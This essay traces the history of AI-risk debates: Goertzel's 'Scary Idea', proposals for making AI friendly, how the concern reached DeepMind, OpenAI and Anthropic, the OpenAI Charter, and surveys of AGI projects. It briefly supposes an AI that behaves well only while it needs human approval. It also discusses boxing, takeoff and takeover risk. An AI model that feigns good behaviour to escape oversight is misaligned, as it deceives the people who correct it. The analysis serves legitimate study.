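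Yudkowsky did not expect to influence careless projects either. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said he had never had much hope of making a random project's AI safe by handing over results when it was about to destroy the world. Its builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start. He added that MIRI did not have to run the project itself. This answers part of Legg's objection, since the institute need not be first. But some careful project still has to be, and Yudkowsky thought existing projects showed far less concern than he wanted.

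The positions were a little closer than the tone suggests. A reply to Legg, apparently also from Nesov, conceded that a plan with a known 1 per cent chance of success counts as a design for Friendly AI, though not a very good one, and that people should use it if disaster is otherwise 99.9 per cent certain. Another commenter concluded that a careful team in a race should keep studying Friendliness until the last moment at which it could still win. This advice is sound if the team can tell when that moment has come. Legg expected it fairly soon. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, reports that Legg ended a talk in London on 31 October 2009 with a slide called "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario".

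### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In 2008 the institute and Novamente provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI, and Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute. OpenCog was the only research he directed there. His relationship with the institute faded after it changed its leader and decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. He gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

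In 2010 Ben Goertzel wrote about OpenCog on his blog, and many readers influenced by the Singularity Institute commented. Several said they hoped his work would fail so that he did not kill everybody. One wrote that going ahead without being 100 per cent sure of safety amounted to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel responded with an essay, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also published on its website. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that building advanced general AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he disputed that this was highly likely.

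Goertzel said he had never seen a clear argument for the Scary Idea, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, so he put one together himself. The first claim is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. He found this reasonably plausible, though he thought that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. The second is that human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon drift into something that had no respect for them. He disagreed, because human values have changed a great deal over time and already take many forms. The third is that a hard takeoff is fairly likely at some level of intelligence, and the fourth is that an AI without a provably Friendly design would probably come out of it with no regard for people's right to exist. Goertzel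 thought a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely before an AI had obviously shown the intelligence of a very bright human. He expected gradual progress up to that point, and he had no strong opinion on how a takeoff would end.

Goertzel's doubts make the Scary Idea less probable, but not safe to ignore. Someone who gives a hard takeoff one chance in four, and a disastrous end to it one chance in two, should put the risk at 12.5 per cent. That is not "highly likely", but a year's delay that reduced the risk by one percentage point would still save more lives than were lost by waiting. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues had described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe, which makes sense even if the catastrophe is unlikely. Goertzel's better argument was that delay would not reduce the risk, because theorists with nothing to experiment on would learn very little.

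Like Yudkowsky ten years earlier, he counted the people who would die during a delay, and he argued that malicious people might misuse other technologies, or early AIs, in the meantime. He turned the remark about the Holocaust around, saying that anyone who held back a beneficial AI because of speculative fears was killing his grandmother.

As further evidence, he named Hanson, Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as people who knew the institute's view well and did not accept the Scary Idea. Bostrom turned out to be a poor example. *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, describes him as arguing that advanced AI may be a major existential risk and that its development needs heavy regulation, perhaps restriction to a small set of government-approved researchers.

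### What the institute's side answered

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, opened a written debate with Goertzel in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012) begins with what they agreed on, including that involuntary death is bad and avoidable with the right technology, and that humanity is on a risky course in general. The Singularitarians had started from these premises.

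The argument about random minds came up again. Anna Salamon of the institute had put it to Goertzel, who answered that it was irrelevant because nobody proposed to build a mind at random. A draft essay, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, quotes this answer and tries to defend the Scary Idea against it. Goertzel was right that the proportion of friendly minds among all possible minds does not give the probability that a careful builder will fail. A random arrangement of aircraft parts will not fly either, but engineers can build aircraft because they understand flight. The defenders of the Scary Idea needed to show that a builder's good intentions would not carry over to the machine. The difficulty of conveying human concepts, which the essay's title refers to, is a better reason for thinking so than the size of the space of minds.

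Goertzel's alternative was to build simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers, assistants for scientists, video game characters and robot maids. Researchers would study how these systems thought and how ethically they behaved, then develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. A 2008 comment signed "Ben G", which mentions OpenCog, takes a similarly mixed view. Its writer doubted that theory alone would produce big breakthroughs, but was glad that people like Yudkowsky were thinking deeply about it, because they could guide the next steps after a practical breakthrough.

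Yudkowsky's argument against Hibbard applies here too, since an artificial toddler may behave well only while it needs people's approval. Experiments can still show how an AI's values change as it learns, or whether its designers have misunderstood their own goal system. Goertzel was right that nobody could find this out by thought alone, but his plan is safe only if he is also right that the early systems will not take off.

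### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt developed the experimental approach in 2012. They did not think that anyone could guarantee the behaviour of beings far more intelligent than people, so they looked for ways to make Friendliness significantly more likely than not:

| Proposal | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Give the AI a full capacity for ethics | Its moral judgement draws on six kinds of memory, including past cases, habits and other people's feelings |
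| Teach it ethics in stages | Teachers set an example, explain and reward, beginning with sharing and leaving abstract justice until later |
| Give it stable goals in a hierarchy | It derives its smaller goals from a few top ones |
| Keep early self-improvement slow | It consults people and other AIs about changes to itself |
| Connect it to the "Global Brain" | It learns from the Internet and from contact with many kinds of people |
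| Help people who disagree to reach a consensus | Long, structured discussions produce shared values for the AI |
| Create a community of AIs | If one starts to go wrong, the others correct it |
| Develop software and ethical theory together | Researchers revise the theory at every stage |
| Start soon | Slower computers and tools keep progress gradual |

They preferred to give an AI explicit top goals, which would govern much of its behaviour but not necessarily all of it, rather than copy human motivation. Humans often abuse power when nobody supervises them, and nobody knows how a human-like mind would behave if it had a robot's body or could outwit everyone else. OpenCog was still far from being governed by such goals. Its characters in a virtual world had demands for energy, certainty and company, and the programmers had not chosen the social demands with Friendliness in mind.

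The fourth proposal, like controlled ascent in 2001, slows an AI down while people check on it. Goertzel and Pitt relied less on counting improvements and more on a built-in wish to consult others. They noted that this was almost the opposite of locking an AI in a box, which they thought would make self-improvement more dangerous.

Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to work out the AI's values, a task that Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition gave to a machine. They imagined a man called Bob Jones who often longs to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. Yudkowsky's scheme would discard Bob's wish because he would rather not have it. Goertzel's earlier proposal, to look for a compact, consistent set of values close to the ones humanity already has, would discard it because few people share it. He and Pitt now preferred a "coherent blended volition", which diverse people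 would create together by exploring possible futures in detail, as opponents in South Africa had done while apartheid was ending. Everyone would have to agree that the blend kept enough of what mattered to them. It is easier to see how to begin this than how to predict what humanity would want if it knew more. But it gives up what Yudkowsky mainly wanted from extrapolation, which was to avoid locking present moral errors into a machine.

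Goertzel and Pitt admitted that a community of AIs offers no protection if one of them goes through a hard takeoff while its ethics change. Several of their other proposals, such as teaching in stages, revising the theory and consulting people, also take too long to work well if ability rises fast. Their last proposal, to start early, was meant to provide more time. They argued that the same ideas would produce an AI more slowly on the computers of 2012 than on those of 2022, which would give ethics more time to keep up. Yudkowsky had likewise thought in 2001 that the best time to build a Friendly AI was soon after AI became feasible. Both arguments omit the possibility that early success would speed up development by attracting money and competitors.

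### Openness and bans

Goertzel and Pitt recognized that terrorists could copy an open-source AI and make it destructive. The institute had come to prefer closed development, but Goertzel and Pitt still leaned towards openness, because outsiders can find mistakes in code they can read and because a secret elite may lose control of its work to a defector or an outside force. They said they could not rigorously weigh the risks of open development against those of closed development.

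They did not expect governments to stop AI. Before an "AGI Sputnik moment", a striking success that shows the public human-level AI is close, a ban would have to separate dangerous research from the ordinary software that companies and armies depend on. A workshop of a dozen experts had tried to devise tests of progress towards general AI but reached no definitive conclusion. After such a moment, countries would see too much advantage in continuing, and a secret AI project is harder to detect than a nuclear test. They also shared Yudkowsky's fear that a partial ban would favour the least scrupulous.

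This is a stronger argument against a ban than against the kind of law Hibbard wanted. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) had called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines, not to prohibit the machines. Hibbard agreed that people would never give up the prospect of wealth without work. A rule about motives lets a country keep most of the benefits, so its government has less reason to cheat. But inspectors would still have to find the secret projects and then determine an AI's motives, which Yudkowsky had said they could not do.

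### Danger, duty and method

Other researchers thought the effort unnecessary or hopeless. Goertzel and Pitt cite Mark Waser, who argued in 2008 that Friendly AI is essentially inevitable because greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation. His evidence came from evolution, human history and the economic advantages of working together. Hugo de Garis thought the odds of a vastly superhuman mind caring about human benefit were extremely small, and compared its likely attitude with the way people exploit less intelligent creatures. Waser's evidence comes mostly from beings that need one another, and de Garis's comparison assumes that a machine will have an animal's selfishness unless someone prevents it. In the 2008 discussion, one commenter dismissed the idea of machines destroying civilisation as a product of too many science fiction films, and worried more that machine intelligence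 would collect the world's wealth and distribute it very unevenly.

Separating three claims makes the replies easier to compare: that a superhuman AI might destroy humanity, that people should act on this risk before such an AI exists, and that they should do so by working out how to make an AI Friendly before building it.

| Researcher | The danger | The duty | The method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard | Accepted | Accepted, and extended to voters and governments | Rejected in favour of learned values and regulation |
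| Goertzel | Accepted as possible, but not as highly likely | Accepted | Rejected in favour of experiments with early systems |
| Legg | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected as too slow, in favour of making the first powerful AI as safe as possible |
| Waser | Thought that intelligence would largely prevent it | Less urgent if he was right | Not needed to make AI cooperative |
| de Garis | Thought it close to certain | Possible only by avoiding such AI or merging with it | Thought it could not work |

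Hibbard, Goertzel and Legg all took the danger seriously enough to propose responses to it, but none of them accepted it as a reason to stop building AI. Legg saw it as a reason to hurry, because if careless people were going to create the first powerful AI, a researcher who worried about safety could do more good by building it before they did.

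## How the concern reached DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2006 to 2022

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, and Mustafa Suleyman. They needed an investor who would pay for research on general AI, and they found Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute. Keach Hagey, a biographer of OpenAI's Sam Altman, told the story in Wired in May 2025 under the title "How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution". That is a strong claim, and the evidence that the leading AI companies got money, contacts and ideas from Yudkowsky's circle is much stronger for some of these than for others.

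### The Singularity Summits and Peter Thiel

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, was an important early donor to the institute. In 2006 he and Ray Kurzweil helped the institute hold the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University. The Summit became a yearly event where people who wanted to build general AI could meet people rich enough to pay for it.

A reader of *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, listed Legg's earlier ties to this community. Legg had commented on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky held their debate. He had discussed the institute's strategy on his own blog, and the institute had given him a cash prize for his work. He took part in the 2010 Summit, where he and Hassabis met Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major venture investor.

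The evidence for that introduction is testimony. The same reader cites two accounts, one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, and one by Altman. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", and said that he had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had no part in founding DeepMind, so he was repeating what he had heard about its funding. He also had a motive to exaggerate, because the remark embarrassed a prominent critic.

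The institute's clearest contribution to DeepMind was access to an investor. Its influence on DeepMind's ideas is harder to show. The reader who listed Legg's ties thought "influenced" was perhaps the wrong word, because Legg and the institute came out of the same intellectual circles. Legg had helped to popularise the term AGI and had developed a theory of machine intelligence with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. His comments in 2008 show that he already accepted the danger and rejected Yudkowsky's plan for dealing with it. In 2011, with DeepMind under way, he told the blogger Alexander Kruel that AI was his number one risk for the century.

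Thiel funded both warnings about AI and a company that meant to build it, so his money did not commit anyone to caution. He later turned against the warnings. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* quotes recordings of a private lecture in which he described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He gave Yudkowsky as an example.

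Google bought DeepMind in 2014, within four years of the Summit. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns against building superhuman AI, quotes Hassabis as saying that the agreement included a commitment to keep pursuing general AI. Google was now funding research that few investors had wanted to support.

### Bostrom's book

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the same year. Much of its argument was familiar to readers of Yudkowsky, but it came from an Oxford philosopher and reached people who did not follow futurist mailing lists. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* calls the book a dense meditation that became a New York Times best-seller. Bostrom argued that true AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that humanity could engineer its own extinction if it did not manage AI's development carefully.

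Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter that August. A reader of *OpenAI Email Archives* wrote that Musk and Altman had both read it and that each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Its effect on their thinking is less certain. A commenter in the same discussion complained that the book made it harder to think clearly about AI because it drew many distinctions but made few claims.

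Altman, who then ran the startup investment firm Y Combinator, left better evidence in two blog posts from early 2015, which *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence* reproduces. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky had weighed stakes against probability in the same way in 2001. Altman recommended *Superintelligence* and thanked several people for reading his drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

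Altman, who proposed OpenAI, wrote these posts before it existed. They establish that he knew the argument, believed its conclusion and was in touch with the institute's director, but they do not prove that Bostrom changed Altman's mind.

The evidence is much weaker for the claim that a conference inspired Musk to start OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, held the conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and Musk attended. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, a post on a forum for people who work on AI safety, lists the conference as indirect support for the companies. But the main evidence for the claim is that OpenAI was founded afterwards, and in the surviving emails Altman is the one who proposes it.

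### A company to get there before Google

Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI.

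Yudkowsky had used the same premise in 2001 to argue against banning AI, and Legg had used it in 2008 to argue against waiting for a complete theory. Altman added distrust of one particular rival. The email does not show that he took the premise from either of them, since he could easily have thought of it himself.

In June 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose a mission "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". The archive Tech Emails reproduces the email from the trial exhibits. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* describes the rest of his plan. A small, elite team would do the work, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would govern it. To avoid conflicts of interest, the staff's pay would not depend on the technology they produced. Musk agreed to the whole proposal.

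OpenAI's founders were afraid of Hassabis as well as of AI. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk's view that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". When Musk later sought control of OpenAI, two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". For the same reason, they objected to any structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself.

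These emails assume, as Yudkowsky's side did in the debate with Hanson, that whoever builds the first AGI may gain overwhelming power. But Yudkowsky had told Hibbard in 2003 that there was nothing to fight over. OpenAI's founders disagreed, and they assumed, at least when they wrote about Hassabis, that an AGI would do what its owner wanted.

Their remedy was also the opposite of Yudkowsky's. He had wanted the first AI to be Friendly and to restrain the others. At OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that everyone should have free access to AI. He did not want one entity to be vastly more powerful than any person. Elektor's *OpenAI* sets this beside Bostrom's control problem, which is how to make a superintelligence act only in ways people want. Musk said in the same interview that having many AIs was probably good. Having many AIs protects people against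 a dictator if each AI obeys its owner. But every additional AI is another chance of disaster if AIs might have their own goals, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2001.

Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards humanity winning, whichever company succeeded. This did not happen, even at the start. Just before the launch, Altman reported that DeepMind was about to try to kill OpenAI by making everyone there "massive counteroffers".

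OpenAI began as a non-profit so that profit would not influence its decisions, although Musk had suggested that an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would probably be better. In February 2016 Altman asked him for $20 million a year for three years, which was a large sum for a charity but a small one for competing with Google. OpenAI later said it had changed its structure to attract the capital it needed. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist*, Hagey's biography of Altman, he mostly equivocated when Hagey pressed him on whether this had caused the arms race that OpenAI was supposed to prevent.

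### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI said it would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. It said its primary duty was to humanity, and promised to avoid uses of AGI that harm people or unduly concentrate power.

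OpenAI's most unusual promise was to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI wrote that it feared competition late in the development of AGI would leave no time for adequate safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

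OpenAI promised to withdraw in favor of a rival whose goals were good enough, though no company had an obvious commercial reason to do so. The promise follows from the belief that a careful AGI made by someone else is better than a hurried one of one's own. Yudkowsky had tried to persuade rival projects of something similar in 2004, but he asked them to give their own opinions no special weight in an AI's goals, whereas OpenAI did not ask its rivals to change their goals.

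The promise has a large gap because it does not apply when the leading project is reckless. In that case, OpenAI's stated aims give it a reason to speed up. OpenAI would also be the judge of whether a rival shared its values, at the moment when it had the most to lose by saying yes. Two companies with identical clauses could both keep competing, each believing that it was ahead or that the other was not careful enough.

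The trigger comes late as well. Suppose that a rival has exactly an even chance of success in the next two years, and that the chance stays constant from month to month. The probability that it succeeds within t years is then

P(t) = 1 − 0.5^(t/2)

If negotiations took six months, there would be a 16 per cent chance that the rival would build AGI before the two sides agreed on terms. If they took a year, the chance would be 29 per cent. A lower threshold would leave more time, but OpenAI would have to give up its own project on weaker evidence.

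*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) summarises a mathematical model of such races by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which the danger rises if there are more projects, if each strongly prefers its own AGI to anyone else's, and if they are about equally capable. A project that is nearly level with its rivals might win by neglecting safety, while one far behind would gain little. The clause works against the preference for one's own AGI, and would reduce the number of competitors if OpenAI ever invoked it. But OpenAI had added a project by starting up, and its Charter required it to stay "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", which kept it close to the leader.

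OpenAI argued that it could not influence the effects of AGI through advocacy alone. This is plausible, since AI companies listen to their competitors, but the same argument gives every worried group a reason to become another competitor. OpenAI still cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023, but left it out of the principles it issued in April 2026, according to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026). Aguirre noticed that OpenAI's description of its mission had also changed, from ensuring that AGI benefits everyone to building an AGI that is safe and benefits everyone. OpenAI could fulfill the original mission by helping a rival, but the later wording requires it to build AGI itself.

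### Anthropic

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which they presented as a company devoted to AI safety. The founders say they left OpenAI because they wanted a greater emphasis on safety.

Anthropic has a more direct connection to Yudkowsky's circle through its funding than through its ideas. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, had long supported the institute and had invested in DeepMind. He led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Amodei's best-known early work on safety, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), took a different approach from Yudkowsky's. It discussed accidents in ordinary machine learning, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to, and said that researchers could study these without invoking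 extreme scenarios. Anthropic's founders shared the worry that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but some of their methods came from working with neural networks, which Yudkowsky had called a poor basis for a safe AI.

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI", as Aguirre notes. The reasoning behind Anthropic was that somebody will build it, and that it will go better if careful people are among the leaders. Altman made the same argument for OpenAI in 2015, and Legg could have made it for DeepMind in 2010. Each new company's case for existing depended partly on the shortcomings of the one before.

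### What researchers believed

Three companies are poor evidence about a whole field. One early survey of people in the field took place in March 2009 at AGI-09, a conference on general AI. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the answers of 21 participants. Eleven were academics, six of them doctoral students. The others included researchers at companies and independent organisations, an administrator at a non-profit and a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

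The researchers asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing like a human, solving problems as well as a child in the third year of school, doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and exceeding human ability. For each, participants gave a best guess and a range of dates. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the median participant put the chance of passing the Turing test at 10 per cent by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. Assuming an extra $100 billion a year in funding moved the estimates by only a few years, although a typo in some copies of the question made the figure $1 billion.

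Asked about danger, participants estimated the probability of a negative outcome for humanity if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company seeking profit. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a magazine summary, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) write that opinions "diverged wildly". Four people put the probability above 60 per cent regardless of who built the AI. Most participants thought the risk depended on the builder, but they disagreed about which builder was worst. Some worried about the AI itself, and others about the people who would control it.

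Four out of 21 is 19 per cent. The 21 were not a random sample of AGI researchers, and even if they had been, the true share could easily have been anywhere from 5 to 42 per cent. AI Impacts points out that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about when AGI will arrive. Goertzel, who helped to run the survey, was also a leading advocate of building AGI. The answers do show that some people working on AGI in 2009 thought disaster likelier than not and kept working on it, but not whether they got the idea from Yudkowsky or whether it changed anything they did.

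*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a later survey, which asked 51 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations what AGI companies should do. Nearly all agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before releasing it and let outsiders audit their work. The respondents included Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and Carl Shulman, who had written a paper with Yudkowsky in 2010. The survey is good evidence of agreement among people already engaged with the problem, but not of how far the concern had spread beyond them.

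### What AGI projects did

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), Seth Baum used websites, research papers and news reports to find 45 projects in 30 countries. He recorded their stated goals and engagement with safety, and reported that most were not active on safety.

Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 and searched more widely, including on GitHub, where programmers share code, and Crunchbase, a database of companies. They found 72 active projects. They also found 25 that Baum had missed in 2017, so they revised his figures to make a fair comparison. They called a project "active" if it had dedicated work on AGI safety, "moderate" if it acknowledged the issue without such work, and "dismissive" if it argued that the concerns were mistaken:

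| Engagement with safety | Baum's 45 projects, 2017 | All 70 projects now known from 2017 | 72 projects, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Nothing identifiable | 26 | 39 | 38 |

The share of projects active on safety rose from 23 per cent of 70 to 25 per cent of 72. In the three years after *Superintelligence* had made the argument famous and OpenAI had used it to raise a large sum, most AGI projects still had made no public statement about safety.

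The labels are broad. A project that both acknowledged the risk and called the worry misguided was labelled "moderate", so four is an undercount of the dismissive projects. One of the companies that Fitzgerald and colleagues discuss wrote only about nearer risks, such as job losses and racial bias. A project may also work on safety without publishing anything about it. The researchers considered this and still thought the figures strongly suggested widespread neglect.

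Baum had described academic projects as seeking knowledge and mostly ignoring safety, and corporate projects as promising to benefit humanity and being more likely to work on safety. The difference looks smaller in the 2020 figures. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 (45 per cent) were active or moderate on safety, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38 per cent). With so few academic projects, relabelling one would change their percentage by almost eight points.

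The table also gives every project the same weight, which is a larger problem. Some projects were one person's hobby, and the largest had more than a hundred times as many staff as the smallest. DeepMind and OpenAI were two of the four largest, and both were engaged on safety. By 2020 the concern had reached a minority of projects, including the two that would matter most. This is roughly what one would expect if it had spread through a few investors and founders rather than through the research community as a whole.

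Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that used deep learning, the method that produced today's leading systems, unless their stated goal was to build AGI. They also searched seven large technology companies, including Alibaba and Amazon, and found no AGI project at any of them.

Later measurements have focused on the few leading companies. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies, now including Alibaba, on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, and three companies failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that existential safety was the weakest category across the industry. The grades measure practice more closely than a count of public statements does, but they rely largely on what companies disclose, and four of the nine did not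 answer the institute's questions. The institute also campaigns on the issue, and its 2015 conference was part of this history.

### Did the warnings start the race?

*The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities* offers seven pieces of evidence that AI progress and predictions of doom feed each other. The title alludes to a parasite that cycles between two hosts. Its writer was confident of the individual facts but unsure whether they formed a true or useful theory, and stressed that the predictions could be correct even if making them had sped up AI progress.

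A warning about AGI might encourage people to build it in at least two ways. It can attract people who hope to profit, because a machine powerful enough to kill everyone is also powerful enough to make its owner very rich. It can also create rivals, because anyone persuaded that the first AGI will decide the future has a reason not to leave it to somebody else. The evidence for the first is Altman's statement that Yudkowsky got people interested in AGI. The rivalry is better documented. OpenAI's founders proposed it in emails as an alternative to Google, in the same year that Altman called the technology humanity's greatest threat.

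Yudkowsky has blamed OpenAI's launch for destroying a growing spirit of cooperation in the field. But his own writing had stressed how much depended on the first AI. He had tried to separate the danger from the question of who would be in charge, but people with money took up both concerns.

Readers of the essay most often replied that profit would have brought AGI about anyway. The surveys partly support this. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues counted AGI projects at Microsoft, Facebook, Baidu, Tencent and Uber, and few people would trace those to a Singularity Summit. But the researchers found none at seven other technology companies with ample money. Commercial interest was not universal, so DeepMind and OpenAI may well have brought AGI nearer by some years, even if they did not make it inevitable. One reader doubted even this, and thought OpenAI's work might not have been pivotal, given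 what others would have done without it.

Another reply came from a reader who compared the charge to blaming Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity for Hiroshima, and argued that a fair judgement has to consider how history would have gone otherwise. If people were going to build AGI in any case, silence might have led to a race between companies that had never heard of the problem, instead of one between worried companies. Some defenders consider it a success that DeepMind and OpenAI took the lead, rather than a bank or a company with no interest in safety.

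The replies and the charge can be compared with a simple sum. Let t be the number of years by which the warnings brought AGI forward, x the added risk of disaster from each lost year of preparation, and b the reduction in risk because the builders had heard the warnings. The warnings did more harm than good if

t × x > b

If they took away three years, and each year would have added 2 percentage points of safety, the builders' greater care has to add more than 6 points to make up for the loss. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The historical evidence suggests that t is greater than zero, and the companies' behaviour is the only evidence about b. The charge should convince anyone who thinks the companies' safety work is mostly for show, but not necessarily someone who thinks it has made a real difference.

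The sum also shows how much the movement's view of the time before AGI had changed. The Singularitarians of 2000 saw an earlier AGI as a benefit. The charge makes sense only to people who believe, as Yudkowsky came to after 2002, that the years before AGI are useful.

### The critique of the ideology

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had led a team on AI ethics at Google, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres reject the terms of this argument. They treat those who fear AGI and those who are eager to build it as one movement. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is a hope that intelligence will spread through space, Rationalism is the community around Yudkowsky's writings, Effective Altruism tries to do the most good per dollar, and longtermism gives great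 weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies share members, funders and a goal, and that they inherit the ambition of twentieth-century eugenics to replace people as they are with something superior. They see the race to AGI as an attempt to reach a utopia that most of humanity never asked for. They say it exploits workers, harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while talk of extinction makes its leaders look responsible.

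Much of the social history is right, and the links from the Extropians' mailing list through the institute, the Summits and Thiel to DeepMind are documented. Some of the early texts also fit the charge uncomfortably well, especially Yudkowsky's passage on the "Shiva-Singularity". But in his later work he tried to keep present-day people alive and give each of them a say.

The theory is less successful at explaining motives across the whole field. Only 5 of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey stated transhumanist goals, while 38 said they wanted to benefit humanity and 26 said they wanted knowledge. Stated goals are a weak guide, since founders may hide unpopular aims, and only three projects admitted to seeking profit though 45 belonged to companies. But the desire for profit may also explain the race more simply than eugenics does.

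James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing version of transhumanism, had answered an earlier form of the critique in 2023. They objected that it lumps together people who disagree about politics and AI, and mistakes their shared intellectual origins for a shared plan. The disputes among Yudkowsky, Goertzel, de Garis and Legg support their point about disagreement. The origin of an argument also doesn't settle whether it is sound. If an AI's goals come from its design and nobody knows how to specify them, that is a problem regardless of who noticed it first.

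Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on where anyone's ideas came from. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical device because they know what it is for and what conditions it has to work in. A system that is supposed to do anything, anywhere has no such specification, so nobody can test it adequately for safety. They conclude that researchers should build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes instead. Yudkowsky also distrusted testing, because of his argument about smiling faces, but he still hoped to build a general AI.

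## Halting or building carefully, 2023 to 2026

Gebru and Torres wanted researchers to give up general AI because nobody can test it adequately. Yudkowsky now also wants them to stop, because he expects what they build to kill everyone. MIRI, which he helped found to build the first Friendly AI, asks governments to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. The leading companies are closer to the advice in *Creating Friendly AI*. They build AI, add safeguards as it becomes more capable and correct their mistakes as they go. In 2026 two of them began to slow down so that the safeguards could keep up.

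### Why MIRI stopped trying to build it first

In late 2020 MIRI told its supporters that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had made limited progress and that it was changing course. Two years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and millions of people could try a capable AI. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for Time he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on such runs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on illegal data centres.

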